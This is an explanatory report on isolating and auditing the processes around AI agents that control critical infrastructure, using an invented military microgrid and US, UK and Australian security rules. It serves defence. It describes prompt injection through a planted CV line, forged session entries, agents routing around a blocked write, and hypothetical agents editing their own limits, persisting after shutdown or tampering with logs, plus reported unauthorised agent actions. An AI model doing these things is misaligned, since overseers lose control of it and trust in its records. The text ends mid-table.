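# Isolating and Auditing the Background Processes of AI-Controlled Critical Infrastructure

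## The system, its core operations and the task of guarding them

In an AI-controlled infrastructure system, an AI model chooses actions, such as commands or target values for a machine, and other software carries them out on equipment like generators, pumps or switches. Government bodies, armed forces and utilities are giving AI this kind of control. Operators rarely look at the ordinary software around the model, which starts it, feeds it data, holds its passwords, writes its logs and should be able to turn it off. Isolating this software means putting it out of the AI's reach wherever the job allows. Auditing it means recording who or what accessed or changed it, in a place where the AI cannot edit the record. Most of the methods come from computer security and are decades old. An AI model is an unusual program to guard against because it chooses its own next step, so nobody can tell what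 it will do by reading its code beforehand.

### Processes, accounts and the kernel

A process is a running program. A background process runs without a window or a person using it, and the computer often starts it automatically, at power-on or at a set time. Unix administrators call it a daemon and Windows administrators call it a service. Examples include clock synchronisation, backups and log collection. An ordinary server runs dozens of these processes at once, so another can run for months before anyone asks what it is for.

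Background processes do not access the hardware directly. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, controls the disk, the memory and the network. To open a file or send a message, a process makes a system call, a predefined type of request that specifies the operation and its target. The kernel then checks the user account under which the process runs. An account may belong to a person or a piece of software, and its privileges are the operations the kernel will allow it to perform. An administrator's account has nearly all privileges. Processors also enforce restrictions in hardware through privilege levels, or rings. The kernel runs in ring 0, with no restrictions, and ordinary programs run in ring 3, with restricted access.

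The kernel grants access to a file based on the account a process runs under, regardless of purpose. If an AI agent and the program that writes its log run under the same account, the kernel will normally let the agent rewrite the log, because that account owns the file.

### From model to agent

A model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the function behaves. The weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Inference means running the model on an input to get an output. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) and repeats this until the text is complete. The function itself has no side effects and no lasting memory, as Li, Huang and colleagues point out in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), so it cannot open a valve by itself.

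An AI agent is a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model, working together in a loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The harness waits for an event, such as a message or a timer. It then combines the request with the earlier conversation, stored notes and descriptions of the available tools into one text, the prompt, and passes that to the model. If the output contains a tool call (a request, in a set format, to run a program with given arguments), the harness runs the program, appends the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

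The harness carries out each of the agent's actions under its own account, with the passwords and keys it holds. Developers usually also add written rules to the prompt, such as "never change the safety limits". Pirch and colleagues call such rules suggestions because they steer the model's output but can be overridden by text that arrives later.

Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to a kernel, the tools to system calls and the model to an untrusted user. Li and colleagues looked for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in present-day agents. They found 11 in essentially the same form and no trace of 65. Most of the missing ones were protections, such as separate privilege levels and logs that the logged program cannot alter. They reached 84 of their verdicts by reasoning from documentation and design, and their experiments covered only three coding tools. The count therefore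 cannot be applied to an industrial controller, though the pattern of missing protections probably can, since agents gained their functions in about three years and operating systems took five decades to develop their protections.

### Equipment that nobody can casually restart

Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares it with office computing. The main worry in an office is who can read or change data, whereas a plant puts human safety first and protection of the process next, because a wrong command can injure somebody or wreck a machine. An office administrator can restart a suspect server, but restarting an OT system may itself cause damage, and operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. OT equipment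 lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment. Many OT systems have no encryption, password protection or error log, and too little spare memory to add them.

The controller that receives the AI's commands may have no room for a monitoring program, and its vendor may withdraw support if somebody installs one. Much of the monitoring therefore has to happen on the AI's own server or on the connection between the server and the controller. NIST also rules out any security measure that impairs safety, so a plan to kill a suspicious process is incomplete unless it covers the work that process was doing, such as balancing a hospital's power supply.

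The example used from here on is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A military base has a microgrid, a small electrical network that can run on its own when the public grid fails. Every 5 minutes, or 288 times a day, an agent reads 400 sensor points (voltages, fuel levels, battery charge, switch positions) and proposes set-points, meaning target outputs, for 12 generators and batteries. That makes 115,200 readings and 3,456 proposed set-points a day, far more than a duty engineer could examine one by one. Separate control equipment, not the agent, adjusts the machines. The agent's server runs unattended. A timer starts the harness, which uses one stored password to open the sensor database and another to submit its proposals.

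### The core operations

The core operations of an AI system are those that keep it running and under supervision. The table lists eight and separates reading from changing, because the two need different protections.

| Core operation | What unseen reading would allow | What unseen changes would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copying the model and running it elsewhere, without limits or logs | Swapping in a model that behaves differently, perhaps only in rare conditions |
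| Harness | Learning which actions it checks and which it lets through | Removing a check, or adding a tool, for every later run |
| Settings, with saved sessions and notes | Learning the permitted ranges and standing instructions | Widening a range, or planting an instruction for the next session to load |
| Credentials | Logging in to other systems as the agent, from any machine | Creating a spare key that still works after staff cancel the old one |
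| Scheduler | Learning when jobs and inspections run | Starting a process at a chosen hour, or restarting one that staff stopped |
| Logs | Finding passwords that careless software wrote there | Deleting or forging the record of everything else in this table |
| Monitors | Learning what sets off an alarm | Silencing the alarm while the screen still looks normal |
| Shutdown mechanism | Learning which processes a stop command reaches | Leaving a process alive after a "successful" stop, or cutting the power at a bad moment |

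There is evidence for several of these. Li and colleagues forged an entry in the saved sessions of three coding tools, and all three loaded it on resumption as if the user had written it. They also found that a task's identifier could refer to a wrapper around the process, so the tool reported a stop while the process kept running. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary of US guidance from October 2026, notes that the agencies single out copied weights and unmonitored inference as ways for an agent to persist, meaning to keep running or regain access after staff have stopped it.

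If an operator could protect only one row, the logs would be a sensible choice. An agent's own tools can typically modify the file that holds its transcript, and Li and colleagues argue that without an independent log, no other defence has a reliable record to check against. If a changed setting leaves no trace, operators may not know to repair it until something breaks.

Total separation is impossible, though, because the microgrid agent has to use a password to read its sensors, and every inference uses the weights. The realistic aim is to limit the agent to the access its task needs and to log every access in a record it cannot alter.

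### An attacker, a fault, or the agent itself

An outside attacker can steer the system. Some attackers use a stolen password, as they did before AI. AI also makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker gets instructions into the text that a model processes. The injection is direct when the attacker types to the model and indirect when the attacker leaves the instructions somewhere the system will later read them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

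David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, which developers can now prevent because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, so it processes both the operator's instructions and the applicant's CV as earlier text from which to predict the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can manipulate it into using the privileges it holds, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. He advises putting limits outside the model, in software that always applies the same rule, and says that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

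Forbidding agents from following any instruction they come across would break them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that a tool's documentation is also outside text, and an agent has to act on it to use the tool. David C passes on a rule of thumb that partly addresses this problem: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The microgrid agent reads mostly numbers, which leaves less room for injection than a mailbox would, though a false reading can still mislead it. If one of the 400 points carried free text, such as a contractor's maintenance remark, the rule would limit the agent to a contractor's privileges, which should not include setting generator output. It would be cleaner to keep the remark away from this agent altogether.

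Faults and misconfigurations can occur without an attacker. For example, a technician might enter a battery's capacity in the wrong unit, or a sensor might stick at last night's value. Even a technically secure system can cause harm through a bad output. NIST lists inappropriate testing and misconfigured systems among the sources of unintentional harm in OT. The agency is also considering dividing its general incident guidance along this line, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, with one part for cyberattacks on AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

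Uninstructed action by the agent is the newest of the causes and the easiest to over-dramatise. Suppose the operator asks the microgrid agent to keep the batteries above half charge. A limit in a settings file blocks the obvious way of doing so, and the agent edits the file without being told to. Guarding against this doesn't require settling what the model "wanted". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, calls significant cases "control incidents". It uses "super intelligence" as the administration's word for AI. It counts an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, which excludes prompt injection.

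That distinction matters for reports and repairs. An intrusion calls for new passwords and a search for the way in, a wrong unit calls for a corrected file, and after an uninstructed action staff would want to pause similar agents as well. The causes can also combine. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a misunderstanding left one developer's test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The distinction matters much less at the boundary. A set-point 20 per cent above a generator's rating is the same message whether an intruder, a typing error or the agent produced it, and the control equipment has to refuse it before anyone knows the cause.

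The agent does place greater demands on the boundary. Protection against faults tends to assume that errors will hit gaps only by chance, but according to National Law Review, the October guidance tells organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

### Anderson's reference monitor

The usual test for a boundary comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Designers had until then assumed friendly users, so their controls were built to catch accidents. Anderson's panel worried about a user with a legitimate account and the right to run programs who tries to take over the machine. An AI agent has much the same access, whatever its intentions.

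The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a subject (a user or program) to use an object (a file, program or device) against a list of what that subject may do. The list can be written as a matrix M, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The monitor lets subject s perform operation a on object o only if M[s, o] contains a. On the microgrid, M[agent, sensor database] would contain "read", M[agent, proposal queue] would contain "add", and M[agent, audit log] would be empty, because a separate program writes the log.

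Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof. If the programs under control can alter it, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always run. If it steps aside for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

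Anderson then applied them to a real system, Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with this check suspended, so the hardware did not check every access. GCOS III could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also wrote that when testers fail to break into a system, all one can say is that its security is unknown.

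Li and colleagues judge that rules in a prompt fail all three requirements, because the model may not follow them, injected text can override them, and nobody can prove what a neural network will do with them. Moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient. In the coding tools they tested, the file tool blocked a write, but the agent could complete the same write through another tool because the check covered only one path.

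A second AI model may be useful as an extra alarm, but the system cannot depend on it to stop forbidden actions. Christodorescu and colleagues object to using a model as the monitor because one that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests still leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to exploit. Their figure is hypothetical, but it can be applied to the microgrid. If an attacker can cause one bad proposal in each of the day's 288 rounds, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, about three get through a day, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^288, or roughly 94 per cent. A determined attacker would do better by looking for wording that passes.

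A range check such as "Generator 4 must stay between 0 and its rated output" does far better, because it takes a few lines of code and an engineer can test it completely. Rules like this are easier to write for infrastructure than for office work, since a set-point is one number for one machine. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how hard it is to write rules for an agent that works a browser through clicks and keystrokes, where a single click means little on its own.

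Few real boundaries fully meet Anderson's size requirement. Li and colleagues rate host sandboxes (restricted environments that the operating system enforces around a program) as fully meeting all three requirements, but their test for "verifiable" is whether somebody can check the policy in advance. Anderson required a complete analysis of the mechanism itself, and a sandbox that relies on the Linux kernel relies on tens of millions of lines of code. Some kernels are small enough for mathematical proof, including seL4, which Li and colleagues cite, but most operators will not be running it. For them, the requirement is more useful as a reason to reduce the amount of code that everything depends on and to distrust any claim that a boundary is certain.

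Anderson acknowledged that a reference monitor depends on the system having correctly identified every user, on doors and cables being secure, and on the hardware working. The monitor also decides only whether an action is permitted, so if the microgrid agent may set Battery 7 anywhere between zero and full output, even a perfect monitor will let it drain the battery at dusk on the coldest night of the year.

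## What government and military rules require

No boundary removes every risk, so someone has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For a US federal computer system, a named official decides this before the system goes into use. The rules that bind this official are mostly general computer-security ones that predate AI agents. Since December 2025, government agencies have also published three joint documents on AI in industrial plants and on AI agents. All three are advisory, so an operator has to follow them only if a contract or the official requires it.

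### Who accepts the risk

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each US agency responsible for protecting the agency's systems, including those that contractors run for it. Circular A-130, a policy of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires an agency to authorise a system before using it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor.

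To prepare, the agency names the people responsible and decides which equipment and software belong to the system. If the microgrid team includes the agent's server but not the machine that stores the weights, the assessors may never look at that machine.

Staff then rate the harm that would result if the system's information leaked, was altered, or became unavailable. Moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. For a civilian system, the highest of the three ratings determines the starting set of controls (specific safeguards), which NIST calls a control baseline. This differs from the baseline that records what should be running on a machine. The microgrid's fuel readings might rate only moderate for secrecy, but a false set-point could cut power to the base hospital, so the system would probably rate high overall.

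The agency adjusts the starting set of controls to its circumstances and puts them in place. Assessors who did not build the system then examine documents, interview staff and run tests. The authorising official receives the security plan, the assessors' report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can authorise the system, authorise it with conditions or refuse.

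Only a government official can authorise the system. A contractor may build, run or assess it but cannot accept the risk for the agency. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk but does not certify that the system is secure. An authorisation often lasts up to three years, or has no end date if the agency monitors the system continuously.

A three-year authorisation is a poor fit for an AI agent whose vendor replaces the model every few months. Agencies must already analyse the effects of changes, but someone has to recognise that new weights are a change. In a draft outline on predictive AI, NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. As a condition of the authorisation, the microgrid's official could require a review whenever the agent gets new weights, a new tool or a wider set-point range.

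If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the agency can reuse the security evidence gathered under FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud services. An agency official still has to authorise the agency's use of the service.

One binding policy, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 from April 2025, deals with AI directly. It presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it controls safety-critical parts of infrastructure such as electrical grids. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight, or else stop using it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing. The memorandum excludes national security systems, a legal category that includes systems critical to a military mission. A microgrid on a military base could be in or out of that category, so its owner has to determine early whether the memorandum applies.

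### Nine controls and the evidence for them

NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-53 lists more than a thousand controls, counting the optional additions to each. Nine of them cover most of the work of isolating and auditing background processes, and all nine are in the moderate and high baselines. The right-hand column below applies NIST's assessment methods to the microgrid agent, but it isn't an official checklist.

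| Control | What it requires | What an assessor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Users, and processes acting for them, have only the access their tasks need | Every permission of the harness's account, with the task that needs it; a refused attempt to change the settings from that account |
| CM-7, least functionality | The system runs only necessary functions and services; from moderate upwards, only software on an allowlist | The approved list next to a live list of running programs and open network ports |
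| CM-8, component inventory | The inventory of hardware and software is accurate and current | An owner and version for the model, harness and each copy of the weights; then the inventory entry for a program the assessor picks from the live server |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Nobody can read, alter or delete logs without authority, and attempts raise an alert | The accounts that can change the log; a failed deletion from the agent's account and the alert it caused |
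| AU-12, audit record generation | The system records the types of event the organisation has selected | The list of event types; fresh records of a test login, a settings change and one proposed set-point |
| SC-7, boundary protection | The system monitors and controls traffic at its edges; from moderate upwards, it refuses whatever nobody has allowed | The reason for each permitted connection; a refused attempt to reach an unlisted address |
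| SC-39, process isolation | Each process runs in its own separate area | How the operating system separates memory; any setting that lets one process inspect another |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Staff can detect attacks and unauthorised connections or use | Where the monitors sit; recent alerts and what staff did about them; a harmless test event that sets off an alarm |
| SI-7, software and information integrity | Tools detect unauthorised changes to selected software and data | Proof that the selection includes weights, harness and settings; a test change and the alert that followed |

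Assessors would run the riskier of these tests on a replica, because a test that stops a real generator could injure someone.

A list of permitted programs and a firewall diagram can both be correct when written and wrong a month later. In the CM-8 row, the assessor therefore starts from the live server. Checking the inventory entries confirms that the listed items exist, but it cannot reveal a program that nobody listed.

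Some of these controls require less than their names suggest. An ordinary modern operating system meets SC-39 by giving each process its own memory. That stops the agent from overwriting the logging program in memory, but if the two share an account, the agent could still access the log file. AU-9 and AC-6 have to prevent that. The high set, unlike the moderate set, also requires the agency to copy its logs to a physically different system or component. For an agent that can run commands, an official could reasonably require the separate copy at either level.

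SP 800-53 also includes Anderson's reference monitor as control AC-25, which repeats his three requirements almost word for word. NIST left AC-25 out of all its starting sets of controls, so it applies only if an agency chooses to add it.

### The unfinished overlays for AI

An overlay is a ready-made adjustment of the SP 800-53 controls for one type of system. NIST's guide to operational technology already includes one for industrial equipment. The agency is also preparing a series for AI, first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026 to follow the 29 September executive order on the term "super intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Documents NIST had already issued kept their old wording.

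No overlay for agents exists yet. Two of the project's five proposed use cases concern agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. NIST plans to cover both in one volume, NISTIR 8605D. In January 2026, NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive-AI volume by the end of June. On 20 October, the NIST project page still had only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, so the schedule seems to have slipped. NIST hopes to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

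The outline's draft text on least privilege covers AI agents and other non-human users, and NIST suggests giving training processes, inference services and monitoring agents separate identities. On the microgrid, that suggestion would support using separate accounts for the harness and the program that writes its log.

The outline lists SC-39, SI-4 and SI-7 as candidates for the predictive-AI overlay but leaves out CM-7, CM-8, AU-9 and AU-12. The omission doesn't exempt an operator from those controls, because NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes that the organisation has already applied the moderate set, which contains all four. The moderate set is not enough for a microgrid that rates high, and NIST has asked reviewers whether to change its assumption.

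### Two guides from allied security agencies

Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The guide is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, though operators can also apply it to older kinds of automation. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

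In their guide, CISA and its partners expected language models to work mostly in the business networks above a plant, on data exported from the equipment. They placed simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. A language-model agent that proposes generator set-points is therefore nearer to the equipment than the guide's typical case. CISA and its partners urge operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved. They also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

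Five months later, six agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It is meant for government, infrastructure and industry, and deals mainly with language-model agents in IT environments. For governance in industrial plants, it refers readers to the December guide. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts more than 100 recommendations in the new document, none of them legally binding.

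For a base or a utility, the most important recommendation from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give it broad or unrestricted access. On a strict reading, this rules out an agent that runs a military base's power supply. Yet the introduction containing this recommendation also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work.

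Separate equipment that blocks dangerous set-points may make the task low-risk, but only if that equipment works, and the task remains sensitive whatever its risk. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and a small change in battery output that staff can reverse five minutes later is very different from disconnecting the hospital. An official who approves the microgrid agent departs from the published advice of the government's security agencies. That is lawful, but the official should record in the file the reason and the protections relied on.

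### What counts as a control incident

The third joint document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, came out on 16 October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote its ten practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA pointed in particular to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw on SP 800-61, NIST's guidance for computer-security incidents, and on NIST's tests of frontier models.

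According to National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these measures to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight, but they may be implicit. An agent can therefore cause a control incident by breaking an unwritten limit, which will make some cases hard to judge. A near-miss is an event that was not a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

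Since "uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an adversary directed, actions caused by prompt injection do not count, and neither do those caused by a backdoor that somebody planted in the model. The same act on the microgrid can therefore fall into different categories:

- If the agent widens a battery's permitted range on its own, that is a control incident.
- If it tries to and the operating system refuses, that is probably a near-miss.
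- If an attacker's hidden text told it to widen the range, that is a cybersecurity incident.
- If an engineer told it to use the wrong range, that is an operator's error.

A control incident originates with the AI, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system. An incident is both when an agent breaks into somebody else's system. The agencies' examples include moving physical equipment in unauthorised ways, so the definition covers power plants as well as laboratories.

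The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, objected in TechRadar that the document leaves out the organisations most likely to be harmed. He noted that four AI developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents between July and October 2026, and he put the true number at more than 80. About half of the cases reached an outside party, and he said none of the affected organisations he listed was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He added that the practices call for monitoring the model, harness, host and network, but not the identities and access tokens a deployed agent uses to act.

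His company has a commercial interest in the subject, and the count of 80 is his own. His criticism of the intended audience is still sound. A utility that uses no agents can be hit by another organisation's agent, and it would find little in the document about protecting itself. His criticism of the definition is weaker, because an injected agent that breaks into a system still causes a cybersecurity incident, for which older guidance and reporting rules exist.

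The agencies tell developers to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them, and the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents. But victims then depend on the developer to notify them promptly, and TechRadar's contributor notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and write related guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

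### US military systems

The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, has its own binding instructions, many of which still carry the initials DoD. DoD Instruction 8510.01 applies the same risk framework that civilian agencies use, with an authorising official who accepts the risk. For national security systems, a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253, keeps the ratings for secrecy, integrity and availability separate instead of applying the highest one to the whole system. A microgrid could then have strict controls against altered commands without equally strict controls on secrecy.

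In September 2025 the department announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It has five phases, from design to operations, and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring than on periodic paperwork. The announcement does not by itself cancel the existing instruction, so anyone bringing an agent onto a base should ask the authorising official to confirm in writing which process applies.

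The department also requires its systems to follow Security Technical Implementation Guides, or STIGs. The Defense Information Systems Agency publishes these long lists of settings for particular products, such as a version of Linux or a database. Each failed check has a severity category, with category I the most severe. A Linux STIG would cover much of the microgrid server, including its accounts, services and audit settings, but not whether the harness should have a particular tool. Where no STIG covers a product, the agency's more general security requirements for that type of technology apply, and assessors have to work out more for themselves.

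A 2022 strategy requires the US Defense Department to reach a target level of "zero trust" by the end of September 2027. Zero trust means checking each user, device and connection every time, on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside the network. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes a newer NSA information sheet that extends this approach to industrial equipment. The sheet offers advice to owners of national security systems, the department's networks and defence contractors' networks. It is not binding, but a base that follows it would also be working towards the department's 2027 target.

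DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the best-known US military rule on autonomy, but it does not apply to the microgrid. The January 2023 version, which may have been revised since, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and expressly excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

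Some of the directive's requirements would suit a power system. A weapon must show its operators clearly what state it is in, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If the weapon can't complete an engagement as its commander intended, it must stop or request more instructions. No comparable directive imposes these duties on an unarmed agent on a base, even though a power failure there could also kill people. The authorising official would have to add them as conditions.

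### How Britain and Australia differ

The UK Ministry of Defence's broader rule, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), applies to AI across the ministry's work, so it would cover AI in a microgrid as well as in a missile. Its first part is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. JSP 936 concerns responsible and dependable use more than the permissions of individual processes, so a British team would still need ordinary security rules to decide who may edit a log.

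In 2023 the British ministry began replacing accreditation, in which a separate authority approved a system's security, with an approach called Secure by Design. The senior person responsible for a project now has to manage its security risks throughout its life. That person can pay for repairs but also wants the project delivered. The American arrangement separates the security decision from project delivery more clearly, but its formal approval can go out of date.

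Australia's rules are closer to those of the United States. Under the government's *Information Security Manual*, an authorising officer accepts a system's security risks before the system operates. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a follow-up notice urging organisations to review the Five Eyes guidance on agents. Like the guidance, the notice was advisory and gave the armed forces no new orders.

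### Which rules bind an operator

Private utilities have their own binding rules. In the United States, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply to owners and operators of the bulk power system, the large generators and high-voltage lines that supply whole regions. The standards require a record of the software and open network ports on important control systems, and a regulator can fine a company that violates them. Most base microgrids are too small for the standards to apply.

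| Rule or guidance | US civilian agency | US military base | Private US utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and SP 800-53 controls | Binding | Binding, through the department's instructions | Only by contract |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Binding | Binding, except for national security systems | Does not apply |
| STIGs | Optional | Binding | Only by contract |
| Directive 3000.09 | Does not apply | Binding for weapon systems only | Does not apply |
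| CIP standards | Only for the bulk power system | Only for the bulk power system | Binding for the bulk power system |
| Joint guidance of December 2025, May 2026 and October 2026 | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| NIST overlay for AI agents | Not yet issued | Not yet issued | Not yet issued |

Advice can become binding without a new law. An authorising official can make a recommendation a condition of approval, and a buyer can write it into a contract. Courts may also use it to judge whether an operator took reasonable care. National Law Review's contributors expect the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care, and Mayer Brown thinks the May guidance may influence regulators. Both are lawyers' predictions about documents less than a year old, but an operator who had an accident after ignoring the advice would still have to explain that choice.

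A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reports. Many defence contractors already have the same deadline for cyber incidents that affect protected defence information or certain critical services. Whether a supplier would have to report an agent that widened its own limits, with no intruder involved, would depend on how the final text defines a security incident.

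## Listing every process, open application and way of restarting

The practical work begins with an inventory, because an official can't sensibly accept the risk of software that nobody knows is there. Many organisations would struggle to produce one. Help Net Security's *The NSA lays out the first steps for zero trust adoption* reports that many are still working out what they own, how access works and who has authority over it. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) calls for zero-trust checks that depend on an inventory, because nobody can check a program that is missing from it.

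An AI system adds items that an ordinary inventory may leave out. Inside Privacy reports that a preliminary draft of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* includes models, keys, agents and data among the things to record, along with their permissions and connections to other systems. A list of running programs would miss many of these, such as keys stored in files, and would also miss jobs scheduled to start later.

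### From a list of processes to a baseline

The team first lists the running processes. For each one, it records the parent (the process that started it), the account it runs under, the program file and its hash. The parent is often the most useful clue. A command window started by an administrator's login probably means somebody was doing maintenance, while one started by the harness means the agent ran a command.

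A hash is a short value that a mathematical function computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and changing one letter in the file gives a completely different result. Nobody is known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a file's hash matches the one recorded when somebody approved it, the file hasn't, for practical purposes, changed since then. A match doesn't show that the file was harmless when it was approved.

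Hashing the program file may also fail to identify what a process is running. Developers write many harnesses in Python, and a Python script runs inside a general-purpose program called an interpreter. Ten different scripts can therefore appear as ten processes with the same program file and hash, so the team also has to record each script and its settings file.

Next, the team lists open applications, meaning every program that is running or holding a file, login session or network connection open. Network connections use ports, numbers that the operating system uses to direct incoming data to the right program. A port that nobody can explain may be a way into the system. Open files matter because a process reading the weights file is probably either running the model or copying it.

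The team then lists everything that starts automatically and gives each item on all of these lists a named owner and a reason. "System process" is not a reason, but "sends the audit log to the log server" is. If nobody can give one, the team can switch the item off on a replica and see what stops working. An entry for the microgrid's harness might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | Python interpreter, running the harness script |
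| Hashes | One each for the interpreter, the script and the settings file |
| Parent | The operating system's service manager |
| Account | One that only the harness uses |
| Connections | Sensor database, proposal queue, the machine that runs the model |
| Start | By timer, every 5 minutes |
| Owner | A named engineer, with a named deputy |
| Reason | Proposes set-points for the 12 generators and batteries |

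Once a second person has approved the entries, they become the baseline, which records what should be installed, running and connected. The team keeps this baseline on another machine, where no account on the agent's server can edit it.

It is safer to take the baseline from a clean server than from the live one, where an unwanted program may already be running and would be listed as approved. The team can build the clean server from the vendors' original files, list what runs on it, and then account for every difference on the live server. According to National Law Review, the October 2026 practices also call for rebuilding from verified baselines after an incident, and they name the weights, harness code, container images and tool configurations. The team should therefore keep clean copies of these as well as their hashes, because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash.

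After that, a program on a separate machine compares the live system with the baseline on a schedule. It has to check for missing processes as well as extra ones, because an extra process may belong to an intruder and a missing one may be the monitor that should have raised the alarm.

Each comparison covers a single moment. If a harness runs for 40 seconds out of every 5 minutes, a snapshot at a random time has a 40/300 chance, about 13 per cent, of including it. Rarer processes are harder to catch. If a process runs for 20 seconds at a random time each day and the team takes a snapshot every hour, the chance of catching it is 20/3,600 on any one day and 1 − (1 − 20/3,600)^30, or roughly 15 per cent, over 30 days. Continuous logging records processes that run between snapshots. The list of scheduled jobs also helps, because a job stays on it between runs.

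CISA (2024) and nine partner agencies report that many organisations tested by CISA's red teams (staff who attack a network with its owner's permission) had no baseline, so their analysts couldn't tell the red team's activity from ordinary work. The agencies also found security staff working apart from the IT staff who knew what was normal, which suggests that neither group should write the baseline alone.

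### Persistence mechanisms

Persistence mechanisms are the ways a stopped process can run again or regain access. Most are ordinary and necessary. For example, the microgrid's server should restart its log collector after a power cut without waiting for an engineer. Auditors still list every mechanism, because stopping a process achieves little if a scheduled job starts it again a minute later.

| Class | How it restores a process or access | What the auditor records |
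|---|---|---|
| Services | The operating system starts them at power-on and may restart them after a failure | Every service, including disabled ones, with its program, account and restart rule |
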